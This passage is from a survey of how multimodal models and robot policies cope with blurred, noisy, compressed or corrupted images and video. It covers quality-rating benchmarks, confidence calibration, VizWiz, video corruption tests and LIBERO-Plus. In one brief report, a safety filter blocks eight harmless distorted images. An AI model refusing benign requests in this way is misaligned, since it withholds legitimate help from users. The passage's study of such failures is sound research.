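ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_i d_i² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Spearman's ρ is 1 when a model ranks the pictures in the same order as the reference scores, 0 when the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Swapping the middle two of four pictures gives a ρ of 0.8. Because ρ depends only on order, a model that rates every picture far too highly can still score 1.

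Such overrating is common. When Wu and colleagues asked two models to rate images in words, they answered "good" 78% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave a 5 to 84% of images. The researchers therefore calculated the rating from the model's raw scores x for the words "good" and "poor":

rating = exp(x_good) / ( exp(x_good) + exp(x_poor) )

The correlations in Q-Bench evaluate image-quality scores that a researcher extracts from a model's probabilities. These scores may be much more accurate than the model's written answers to a user.

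The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. "Distortions" covers flaws of the whole image, such as blur and noise, and "other" covers attributes such as colour and composition.

| Respondent | Distortions (%) | Other (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 37.2 | 38.5 | 37.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.0 | 67.3 | 60.1 |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL | 56.8 | 70.4 | 64.4 |
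| GPT-4V | 70.6 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| Junior participants | 75.6 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| Senior participants | 79.7 | 79.5 | 81.7 |

GPT-4V roughly matched the junior participants overall but scored 5 points lower on distortions. LLaVA-1.5 was only 11 points better than guessing on distortions. InternLM-XComposer-VL did best in the rating task, with an average correlation of 0.54 over seven image collections. NIQE, a simple statistical method from 2013, averaged 0.39.

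*Q-Bench+* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added questions about pairs of images, such as which of the two is clearer. People find it easier to compare two images than to judge one alone, but of the 24 models tested, only GPT-4V was more accurate on pairs than on single images.

### Training models to describe and rate damage

In *Q-Instruct*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) blamed the poor results on training data that rarely mention picture quality. They had 39 trained people write 58,000 comments on 18,973 images and used GPT to turn these into 200,000 training examples. Adding the examples to LLaVA-1.5-7B's training raised its accuracy on Q-Bench from 60.1% to 69.3%, and its accuracy on questions about distortions from 48.0% to 65.3%.

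After training, the models' descriptions became more relevant, by an average of 0.31 points out of 2, but their precision rose by only 0.04. The training evidently did more to make the models discuss quality than to make them describe it correctly. InternLM-XComposer-VL's rank correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.71 on KADID-10k, a collection of artificially distorted images that were not in the new training data. Some collections that supplied training images showed larger gains, but these are weaker evidence because the people writing the comments could see the mean ratings.

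*Depicting Beyond Scores* (You, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced DepictQA, a model trained to compare two damaged copies of a picture with the original. On traditional distortions, it chose the better copy 80.3% of the time, close to the human score of 80.8%, but human judges accepted only 64% of its descriptions of damaged images and 53% of its explanations for comparisons. An acceptable answer had to name the main distortion, make no serious mistake in comparing the images and not contradict itself.

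In a test on 100 examples, GPT-4V's explanations were about as acceptable as DepictQA's (52%), but it chose the better picture 65% of the time, compared with 90% for DepictQA. LLaVA-1.5, which was not trained to assess image quality, mentioned the distortion in 24% of its descriptions when it saw only the damaged image.

### Reinforcement learning and written reasoning

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to rate image quality. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and is rewarded for a correct answer in the right format, regardless of its reasoning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way in *Q-Insight*. The model is rewarded if its rating is within 0.35 points of the mean human rating on a five-point scale. On artificially damaged images, it receives 0.25 for naming the right type of damage and another 0.75 if the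 severity level is also right.

| Damage | Type correct (%) | Severity level correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100.0 | 59.7 |
| Blur | 97.6 | 44.4 |
| JPEG compression | 100.0 | 55.4 |
| Darkening | 90.3 | 32.3 |
| None | 76.0 | – |
| Average | 92.8 | 48.0 |

Naming these four kinds of damage is nearly a solved problem, at least on images that resemble the training set. Judging severity is harder, though the scoring is strict, with five levels and no credit for an answer one level off. The model also reported damage in 24% of undamaged images.

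The model's ratings agree well with people's on photographs like those it trained on, with a rank correlation of 0.92 on KonIQ-10k. The correlation falls to 0.74 on KADID-10k and 0.47 on PIPAL, a collection of images processed by restoration software and similar programs. Training the model to name damage as well as rate quality, rather than only rate quality, raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.82 on CSIQ, another set of artificial distortions.

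*VisualQuality-R1* (2025) rewards a model for ranking images correctly by quality instead of matching a numerical score. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models with both kinds of reward and tested whether the ratings depend on the written reasoning. They kept the image but replaced the model's reasoning with what it had written about another, randomly chosen image. The table gives rank correlations on KADID-10k for untrained models and for models trained on that dataset.

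| Model | Own reasoning | Reasoning about another image |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 7B | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Untrained, 32B | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Rewarded for close ratings, 7B | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Rewarded for close ratings, 32B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Rewarded for correct order, 7B | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The wrong reasoning almost completely misled the untrained models but hardly affected the trained 7B models, which must have based their ratings mostly on the image. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler changed the correlation by 0.05 or less in all five models. So when a trained model describes a picture as badly blurred and then rates it low, the description is weak evidence of why it gave that rating.

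Li, Zhu and colleagues also found that the gains from training partly reflect more consistent answers. On kinds of images that were not in the training data, averaging many ratings from the untrained model often matched or beat a single rating from the trained one. In another experiment, they added text to the training input that correlated with the human ratings but had nothing to do with image quality. The models learned to use this text, so a high correlation with human ratings can come from a shortcut in the data.

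Newer raters examine parts of the picture before answering. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found earlier models' reasoning unreliable, so in *Zoom-IQA* they trained a model to base its judgement on key regions. *Q-DeepSight* (2026) lets the model call image tools as it reasons. Enlarging a region may help a model find local damage, but the swapping experiment would still be needed to show that the model's rating depends on what it wrote.

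### Photographs taken by blind people

Most images in these tests come from social media, professional photographers or software, but VizWiz, which Gurari and colleagues introduced in 2018, contains photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. Its labels mark quality flaws and questions that can't be answered from the picture. Crowd workers found about 28% of the questions difficult to answer, according to *BLaVe-CoT* (2025). *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites a study in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible.

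Researchers test current methods on VizWiz. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) found large differences in accuracy between models. *HalluPrism* (2026) tells models to reply "unanswerable" when the image is too unclear or doesn't contain the answer.

Overall accuracy can't show whether a model declines to answer at the right times. If 28% of questions were truly unanswerable, a model that always declined would score 28%, while one that never declined could score up to 72%. A developer needs to measure both the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines and the share of answerable ones that it declines. It is uncertain how well today's strongest models do on either measure.

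A correct answer of "unanswerable" doesn't show that the model noticed poor image quality, because the photograph may be sharp but miss the object. In that case, the user should move the camera rather than hold it still. Asking for a new photograph helps only people who can take a better one. *It's trained by non-disabled people* points out that earlier research concentrated on helping blind people take good pictures and paid less attention to how errors affect them when they can't.

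### Does a poor picture make a model more cautious?

The most direct test would have a model judge how blurred a picture is, then check whether the same model becomes less confident in its other answers about that picture. A search up to early December 2026 found no experiment that measured both, though several studies have measured the change in confidence alone.

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence in their answers about images degraded by noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression. On easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the corruption increased, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. On hard questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly. In one example, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With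 moderate noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

The models sometimes refused to answer at high severities. Under defocus blur, GPT-4V refused most often and had the best-calibrated confidence. Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded refusals from the accuracy figures, so part of this advantage may come from skipping the hardest images. A refusal also does not necessarily mean that the model recognised the damage. Gemini's safety filter blocked eight harmless images, probably because it misclassified heavy distortion as explicit content. The test had only 36 easy and 29 hard questions.

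Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 photographs of food with four answer options each. Darkening the photographs to 15% of their brightness and adding noise cut Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give. Its average stated confidence was still 87%, and stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) also reports that confidence stays stable while accuracy falls sharply as noise increases.

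Ferdous argues that the model has better information about its errors than its stated confidence conveys. On clean photographs, the average probability of the words in its answer ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 92% of the time, compared with 49% for stated confidence. But the model made only one error on the 100 clean photographs, so both figures depend on where that one answer fell in the ranking. The evidence is weakest in severe darkness, where the model made 78 errors and a warning would be most useful. There, word probability did little better than chance, at 62%, and stated confidence scored 68%.

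A model can also show caution by answering "unknown" when a test offers that option. Lan and colleagues found that some models usually choose "unknown" for very noisy pictures. They also tested milder damage. When they blacked out half of each picture, a Gemma 3 model's accuracy fell from 89% to 80%, but its "unknown" answers rose only from 3% to 6%. These models may react to obvious damage across the whole image but miss that one important part is gone.

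Two newer benchmarks test caution more closely. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) blurs individual pieces of text in scientific figures. It scores whether the model reports that something is unreadable separately from whether it gives a specific answer, since a model can do both. It also distinguishes text that cannot be recovered from values that a careful reader could infer from the rest of the figure. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) tests whether models decline to answer when nothing in the prompt suggests that they may.

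### Using a quality score to decide whether to answer

If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and declining is worth 0, a model should answer only when its probability p of being right satisfies

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least 80%. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence would almost always meet that threshold, even on dark photographs where the model is right 22% of the time. Ferdous therefore recommends a separate quality check before the image reaches the model.

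Such a check needs a low false alarm rate. Suppose 5% of the photographs sent to an app are damaged, and a detector performs like Q-Insight, flagging about 97% of damaged photographs and 24% of undamaged ones. Out of 1,000 photographs, it would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag 228. More than four in five requests for a new photograph would be unnecessary, and users would probably learn to ignore them.

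Quality benchmarks can show that a model detects blur, but even a perfect quality rating doesn't establish whether a question can be answered. That depends on whether the blur covers what the user asked about. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, defocus blur lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on reading text but left its score on illustrated science questions almost unchanged, at 65.2 against 64.9. Similarly, a blurred background can make a portrait look better to people while making a street sign behind the person unreadable.

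Hao and colleagues' prompt for CLEAR tells the model to judge whether the damage prevents a confident answer and, if so, to generate a repaired version first. To test whether a model's quality judgement affects its answers, an experimenter could ask about the same damaged picture in two separate conversations, one about its quality and one about its content, so that the quality question doesn't make the model more cautious about content. Some content questions should remain easy to answer despite the damage. A model that uses its quality judgement well should decline questions about unreadable details more often when it has correctly named the damage, and still answer the easy questions.

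## Video tests with corrupted and missing frames

Unlike a single photograph, a video may show a label clearly in one frame even if it is too blurred to read in another, so a model can sometimes still answer questions about it. This depends on which frames the model receives and how the corruption changes over time.

### How a video reaches the model

Most video-language models extend the image pipeline. Software decodes the file and selects some frames, which pass through the same stages as a photograph. Their tokens then reach the language model in order. Some models merge neighbouring frames on the way; Qwen2.5-VL combines them in pairs, which halves the number of tokens.

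Jahagirdar, Kukleva and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Video*, describe two common ways to select frames. Uniform sampling takes a fixed number, evenly spaced over the whole video. Fixed-rate sampling takes r frames per second from a video of T seconds, up to a limit:

number of frames = min( ⌊rT⌋, N_max )

A model given 32 evenly spaced frames gets one about every 2 seconds from a one-minute clip, but only about every 2 minutes from an hour-long film.

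Using more frames can also lower the resolution of each one. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave the Qwen models up to 768 frames per video, with a total limit of about 25 million pixels across all frames. That allows 786,000 pixels per frame for 32 frames but only 33,000, or roughly 181 by 181, for 768.

Video decoders can pick different frames under the same settings. When Jahagirdar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B four frames per video, it scored 59.2% with one decoder and 49.1% with another on MVBench, a set of questions about short videos. A corruption test should therefore use the same decoder for the clean and damaged versions.

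### Why the timing of the damage matters

- **The same damage on every frame**, as from a dirty lens or wrong focus, can hide a detail throughout the video.
- **Damage that changes from frame to frame**, such as sensor noise, hides different details each time. Averaging several frames of a still scene would reduce this noise, as shrinking an image does, although a model may not do anything like this, and movement makes it harder.
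- **A few ruined frames** leave the others intact.
- **Dropped or repeated frames**, as when a stream freezes, can remove an event or make it seem to last longer.
- **Shuffled frames** keep every visual detail but lose the order of events.
- **Compression errors** can spread. Formats such as H.264 store most frames as changes from other frames, so one wrong bit can damage several frames in a row.

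*Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) criticises earlier video-retrieval benchmarks for mostly applying image corruptions one frame at a time, which misses effects such as errors that spread across frames.

Suppose a model samples 8 frames and 2 of them, chosen at random, are ruined. If n is the number of sampled frames, m the number ruined and k the number that show an event, the chance that the damage hides the event completely is

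P(event hidden) = C(m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An event visible in one frame disappears 2 times in 8, or 25% of the time. An event visible in two frames disappears 1 time in 28, or about 4%, and one visible in three frames never disappears completely. But the damage still hits at least one of those three frames 64% of the time, which could matter if the question is how often something happened.

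Damage often comes in bursts. If the two ruined frames are always neighbours, an event visible in only two neighbouring frames disappears 14% of the time, instead of 4%.

Sampling alone can lose far more information than frame corruption does. Eight frames spaced evenly across a one-minute video are 7.5 seconds apart, so a one-second event has only about a 13% chance of appearing in any of them. If two of the frames are unusable, the chance falls to 10%.

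### Early tests of retrieval and tampering

Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations*, tested models that find the video matching a written caption. They applied 18 types of visual change at five severities. The table shows the share of their clean retrieval performance that four models kept when clips of about 10 seconds were altered. The models had not been trained on the dataset containing these clips. "Digital" covers compression, and "temporal" covers changed sampling rates and reversed, shuffled or frozen frames.

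| Model | Noise (%) | Blur (%) | Digital (%) | Camera movement (%) | Temporal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-NCE | 24 | 59 | 42 | 78 | 88 |
| VideoCLIP | 22 | 61 | 62 | 84 | 95 |
| UniVL | 27 | 61 | 61 | 85 | 96 |
| FIT | 81 | 79 | 88 | 97 | 103 |

Schiappa and colleagues conclude that the models attend more to scenes and objects than to motion. The task may also explain the small losses under temporal corruption, because a caption about a girl doing gymnastics fits the video whatever the order of its frames. The three models that did badly under noise, MIL-NCE, VideoCLIP and UniVL, are not independent evidence, since VideoCLIP and UniVL use visual features from MIL-NCE's network. FIT has a different encoder.

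In *MVTamperBench*, Agarwal, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested whether models notice when a video has been edited. They took 3,487 videos from MVBench and altered one second in the middle of each by dropping it, covering it with a black rectangle, repeating it, turning it upside down or replacing it with footage from another video. They then asked 45 models whether each video showed signs of tampering, using equal numbers of altered and unaltered videos.

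The F1 scores, which reflect both missed edits and false alarms, were below about 0.07 for a quarter of the models and above about 0.85 for another quarter. Model size had almost no correlation with the score (0.05). The weakest models did slightly better on the black rectangle than on the other edits, and the middle group did worst on dropped and substituted footage.

Part of the spread in MVTamperBench scores may come from models favoring one answer, since a model that always answers "no" scores 0 and one that always answers "yes" scores 0.67. Some models may also never have received the altered second, because eight evenly spaced frames from a 20-second video are 2.5 seconds apart, and a one-second edit can fall between two of them. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't detect the edit. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model still answers other questions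 about the video correctly.

### Corruption benchmarks for current models

*Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) introduced PVRBench, a benchmark with over 9,000 videos and about 51,000 questions on indoor, outdoor and robot-like scenes. Its 12 disturbances cover lighting, camera motion, weather and objects that block the view. The effects follow the depth of the scene and continue smoothly between frames. All the models below received 32 frames.

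| Model | Clean (%) | Average disturbed (%) | Blocked view (%) | Drop (points) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 62 | 55 | 52 | 7 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 51 | 47 | 8 | 86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 44 | 41 | 9 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57 | 45 | 41 | 12 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51 | 33 | 28 | 18 | 65 |

The 35% drop the paper reports for open models is relative, and corresponds to an 18-point drop in accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 18-point figure is uncertain because another table gives this model's original accuracy as 43%, which would reduce the drop to 10 points. The paper's formula for disturbed videos also shuffles the frames, although the text describes the benchmark as coherent over time. If the test videos were shuffled, some of the accuracy loss would come from the shuffling.

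*Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (2026) used the same corruption software and reports lower clean scores, such as 37.4% for GPT-4o and 26.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These two models again kept about 86% and 65% of their clean scores. This agreement supports the estimated size of the effect, but only for the kinds of damage this software produces.

GRAPE-Bench covers newer models and has 32,523 questions about synthetically corrupted videos. Each corruption has one fixed strength. The table shows averages across 23 open models on everyday videos.

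| Corruption | How the software makes it | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured glass | translucent patches, local blur and tint | 80.8 | 60.6 | 20.1 |
| Defocus | Gaussian blur | 81.6 | 67.5 | 14.1 |
| Low bitrate | heavy H.264 compression | 80.6 | 69.6 | 11.0 |
| Wet lens | fixed droplets that distort the view | 82.1 | 71.5 | 10.6 |
| Underexposure | darkening | 80.7 | 71.1 | 9.6 |
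| Motion blur | blending of neighbouring frames | 80.6 | 73.5 | 7.1 |
| Overexposure | brightening and clipping | 81.6 | 75.9 | 5.7 |
| Bit errors | damage to the compressed file | 80.7 | 76.4 | 4.4 |

Bit errors, which can leave some frames intact, did the least harm. This fits the idea that undamaged frames compensate for damaged ones, but overexposure also did little harm, even though it affects every frame. The corruptions also differ in strength and apply to different videos, so ranking them by harm can't separate the effects of timing and severity.

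On driving videos, synthetic snow lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, rain by 8.9, fog by 8.7 and darkness by 6.4. Larger models answered more questions correctly under corruption, but their accuracy didn't always fall less. Qwen3.5's accuracy on all corrupted videos rose from 56.0% with 0.8 billion parameters to 63.8% with 2 billion and 80.3% with 27 billion, while the drop caused by corruption went from 10.4 points to 11.3 and then 7.9.

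He, Zhang and colleagues also collected 572 driving videos, mostly from real rain, snow, fog and night. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 87.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 86.4% and the open model Kimi K3 at 85.4%. Some models ranked differently in synthetic and real conditions. Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in all four synthetic conditions but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in all four real ones.

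This reversal is weak evidence that tests with synthetic weather are misleading. The published accuracies and drops imply that Gemma already led by about 2 to 4 points on the clean versions of the synthetic set, so differences in scenes and questions may explain much of the change. The real footage has no clean counterpart, so we can't measure how much the weather reduced accuracy.

### Ordinary compression

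Compression milder than GRAPE-Bench's does little harm to accuracy. In H.264, a higher constant rate factor (CRF) means stronger compression, which gives smaller files and lower video quality. In *Rethinking Video Storage for AI Training* (2026), accuracy was 65.87% on the original videos, about 66% at CRF 18 and 28, and 63.82% at CRF 48.

*Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) found that three older models' overall accuracy at CRF 38 stayed within 1% of the baseline. For 87% to 90% of questions, a model gave the same answer at all six compression levels. The paper attributes this mainly to questions that barely require the video and calls it a robustness illusion. For one type of question, 30 of the 50 videos at CRF 38 failed to decode, and the software recorded the missing answers as errors, which could easily be mistaken for a sudden collapse in accuracy.

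### Spatial damage and lost order

Current models also seem to depend little on frame order. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B with 32 frames in random order. Across 51 benchmarks, the models kept a median of 96% of their normal accuracy. In GRAPE-Bench, where the corruptions damage the picture, models kept about 84% to 91%. The two tests use different questions, but the smaller loss from shuffling matches what Schiappa and colleagues found in 2022.

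Removing most of a video reduces model performance more than disrupting the order of its frames. When Song and colleagues gave the models frames from only one continuous tenth of each video, the median share of performance kept fell to 78%.

Shuffling can also change the correct answer. If a video shows someone opening a box and then a letter, reversing the two events makes "the letter" the right answer to "what did the person open first?" *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency* (2025) deliberately rearranges events into an order that conflicts with common sense, and its wrong options include the answer that prior knowledge would suggest.

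### Do more frames help?

On clean videos, more frames usually help up to a point. Jahagirdar and colleagues raised the number of frames given to Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 4 to 128. Its accuracy on Video-MME, which includes videos up to an hour long, rose from 50.0% to 65.5%. On MVBench's short clips, it rose from 59.2% to 69.0% at 64 frames, then fell to 68.0%. InternVL3.5-4B did best with 32 frames on Meta-Video and lost 1.6 points by 128. Too many frames can even make a model return empty answers, as *VideoSTF* (2026) reports for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B at 32 frames.

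A model given more frames may still fail to use what they show. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests models on questions about very brief events. Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9% at 1 frame per second to 38.3% at 5, but fell to 36.6% at 16. Two people checked 300 examples at 8 frames per second and judged that the sampled frames contained enough evidence in 278 to 291 of them, depending on the open model. The models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly.

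The benefit of sampling more frames from a corrupted video should depend on how the corruption is spread over time. If each frame is unreadable with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of losing all k sampled frames that show an event is qᵏ. If q is 25%, doubling the sampling rate so that the event appears in two frames instead of one lowers this probability from 25% to about 6%. If dirt on the lens covers the same spot throughout, extra frames help only when the object or camera moves.

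Testing this would require varying both the number of frames and the share that are damaged. *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos* (2026) varies the share, corrupting either half or all of a clip's frames.

### How many questions need more than one frame?

Shuffling a video's frames tests temporal understanding only on questions that depend on frame order. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's questions do, and a model answers 80% of those correctly. If shuffling makes it guess among four options on those questions, its total score falls by only 5.5 points.

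Ok and Lee (2025), in *TempCore*, estimated how many questions depend on seeing the right frames. They ranked each video's frames by how well they matched the question and its correct answer, then gave eight models either the 32 best or the 32 worst matches. In six benchmarks, between 5.5% and 31% of questions depended on which frames the models saw, counting only questions that models also tended to miss without any frames.

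These figures don't directly measure the need for temporal reasoning. In a clip of a few seconds, the best and worst 32 frames show nearly the same things, so a question about the order of events could seem not to depend on which frames are chosen. A question that one particular frame answers would seem to depend on the choice, even though it requires no temporal reasoning.

*ViTexQA* (2026) found that only about 13% of questions about text in videos in one earlier dataset, and 18% in another, required more than one frame. Song and colleagues' results are less extreme. After excluding 35 of 115 benchmarks on which models came close to their full score without any video, they found that a single frame came within 5 points of the full score on only 8 of the 78 remaining benchmarks with complete tests. Together with the shuffling results, this suggests that models often gain from several frames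 but treat them much like an unordered set of photographs.

*DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) sorts questions by the visual input GPT-4o needs to answer them. It tests each question with no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames, asking it five times per condition with the answer options rearranged. GPT-4o passes a condition only if all five answers are correct, and a question counts as temporal only if GPT-4o passes with ordered frames and fails the other three conditions. The labels depend on GPT-4o's abilities, so a stronger model might answer some "temporal" questions from a single frame. Experimenters could label questions this way before corrupting the videos, then report the drop in accuracy on temporal questions separately.

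## Robot trials with changed or degraded camera images

A robot's camera also produces video, but the robot's movements determine what the next frames show. A poor image can cause a wrong movement, which can leave the camera with an unfamiliar view and make the next decision harder.

### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, called the backbone, and train it on recorded robot movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenVLA, an open policy with 7 billion parameters. It processes the image and the instruction as other multimodal language models do, but outputs a movement instead of a written answer. Each movement has seven components: three for position, three for rotation and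 one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides each component's range into 256 steps and predicts one step for each component.

The π0 family of policies adds a smaller network, the action expert, which generates a series of movements at once. In the simulations in *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026), the later π0.5 made five movements, lasting a quarter of a second in total, before it received new images.

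If a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and the robot can't recover from a mistake, then

P(task succeeds) = pⁿ

If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, each independently with probability p, the success rate is about 60% for p = 0.99 and about 22% for p = 0.97. Real robots don't meet these assumptions. A policy can retry a missed grasp, which raises success, while a smear on the lens can cause the same error at every step. Early errors also make later ones more likely. When Suh and colleagues froze the image from the robot's wrist camera, the commands had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the normal ones for the first 20 steps, but close to zero by steps 50 to 79.

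### Scene changes and degraded images

Robotics papers use "visual perturbation" for two things. A scene change alters the lighting, the background, the objects on the table or the position of the camera. Degraded input alters the image of an unchanged scene through noise, blur, dropped frames or a dirty or blocked lens. Blur doesn't change which movement is correct for the robot, but moving the camera changes how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room. The two categories overlap, since a dark room is a scene change that also degrades the image.

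Early tests focused on scene changes. *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024) varied lighting, textures, object sizes and camera position, among other factors, and reported that results in simulation closely matched those on physical robots. *VLATest* (2024) generated 18,604 simulated scenes and tested seven policies on four tasks.

### LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues started from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark on which the best policies succeed almost every time. They took its 40 tasks and varied seven things:

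- **Camera:** the distance, position and direction of the camera that views the whole scene.
- **Starting pose:** the initial joint angles of the arm.
- **Instruction:** rewordings, including longer and less direct ones.
- **Light:** colour, direction, highlights and shadows.
- **Background:** the textures of walls, floors and tables.
- **Blur and fog:** four kinds of blur, plus fog. The paper calls this "sensor noise", although it includes no pixel noise.
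- **Layout:** extra objects, or a new position for the target object.

Each has 2,000 generated variants, so the sampling error on a success rate is only about 2 percentage points. The table gives success rates in percent for the ten policies.

| Policy | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Blur and fog | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
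| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
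| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

On average, a changed camera position lowered success rates by 62 percentage points, a changed starting pose by 60, and blur and fog by 40. The other four changes each lowered them by 23 to 30 points. A second camera view helps considerably. Under blur and fog, OpenVLA-OFT lost 20 points with its wrist camera and 44 without it. When the researchers blacked out only the scene camera, three policies still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time.

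Some of the apparent robustness comes from policies ignoring their input. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. When the researchers named a different target object, the policies usually fetched the original one. Moving the target lowered success sharply. A policy that has memorised where to reach can seem robust to any change that leaves the target in place.

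Fei and colleagues also combined changes in pairs and found that the effects compound. If a model keeps 80% of its successes under one change and 75% under another, it would keep 60% under both if the effects were independent. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than this method of calculation predicts.

The final benchmark has 10,030 variants, after Fei and colleagues removed many easy cases. The best of the ten policies above scored 69.6% on it, and later policies score higher. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 8,027 successes (80.0%) for the policy ABot-M0 without extra training, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy, 2.1 points above π0.5.

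### Image corruptions and camera faults in simulation

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied ImageNet-C's corruption types to LIBERO's camera images and ran 500 attempts on each of LIBERO's four task suites. Their own policy, also called StableVLA, is a version of VLA-Adapter with a different projector. The rates below are averages over the suites and 18 or 19 corruptions.

| Policy | Parameters (billions) | Clean (%) | Severity 3 (%) | Severity 5 (%) |
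|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 | 96 | 86 | 59 |
| π0.5 | 3 | 97 | 87 | 63 |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.5 | 96 | 77 | 40 |
| StableVLA | 0.5 | 97 | 89 | 67 |

Corrupted images reduced success more on long tasks, which is consistent with the compounding calculation. At severity 5, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 72.1% of the time on the spatial-relations suite but only 40.3% on the long-task suite, although its success rates on the two suites were similar with clean images.

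Damage that hides part of an image can lower a model's success rate more than noise spread over the whole image. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, found that π0.5's success rate fell only from 90% to 87% under strong pixel noise, but to 68% with simulated water drops and to 2% when black lines covered half the image.

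*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies with 22 kinds of disturbance, using 200 attempts at each of three strengths. Covering 10% to 40% of the image was the most harmful, and the policies kept an average of 33% of their success rate without disturbances. Motion blur affected the policies very differently, with UniVLA keeping 2% of that rate and the most robust policy keeping 69%.

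Some of these losses look too large to come from the disturbance alone. One policy, TBD-VLA, lost about a third of its successes under the mildest motion blur and no more than that under the strongest. Even the least harmful disturbance, adding irrelevant objects to the scene, reduced the policies' successes by 22% on average. An unintended difference between the clean and disturbed runs could explain part of these losses.

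Suh and colleagues compared a camera that turns black with one that keeps sending an old frame, using 450 attempts per condition. π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when the scene camera turned black and 13.1% when the wrist camera did. Frozen images lowered success below 10% for both π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T policy.

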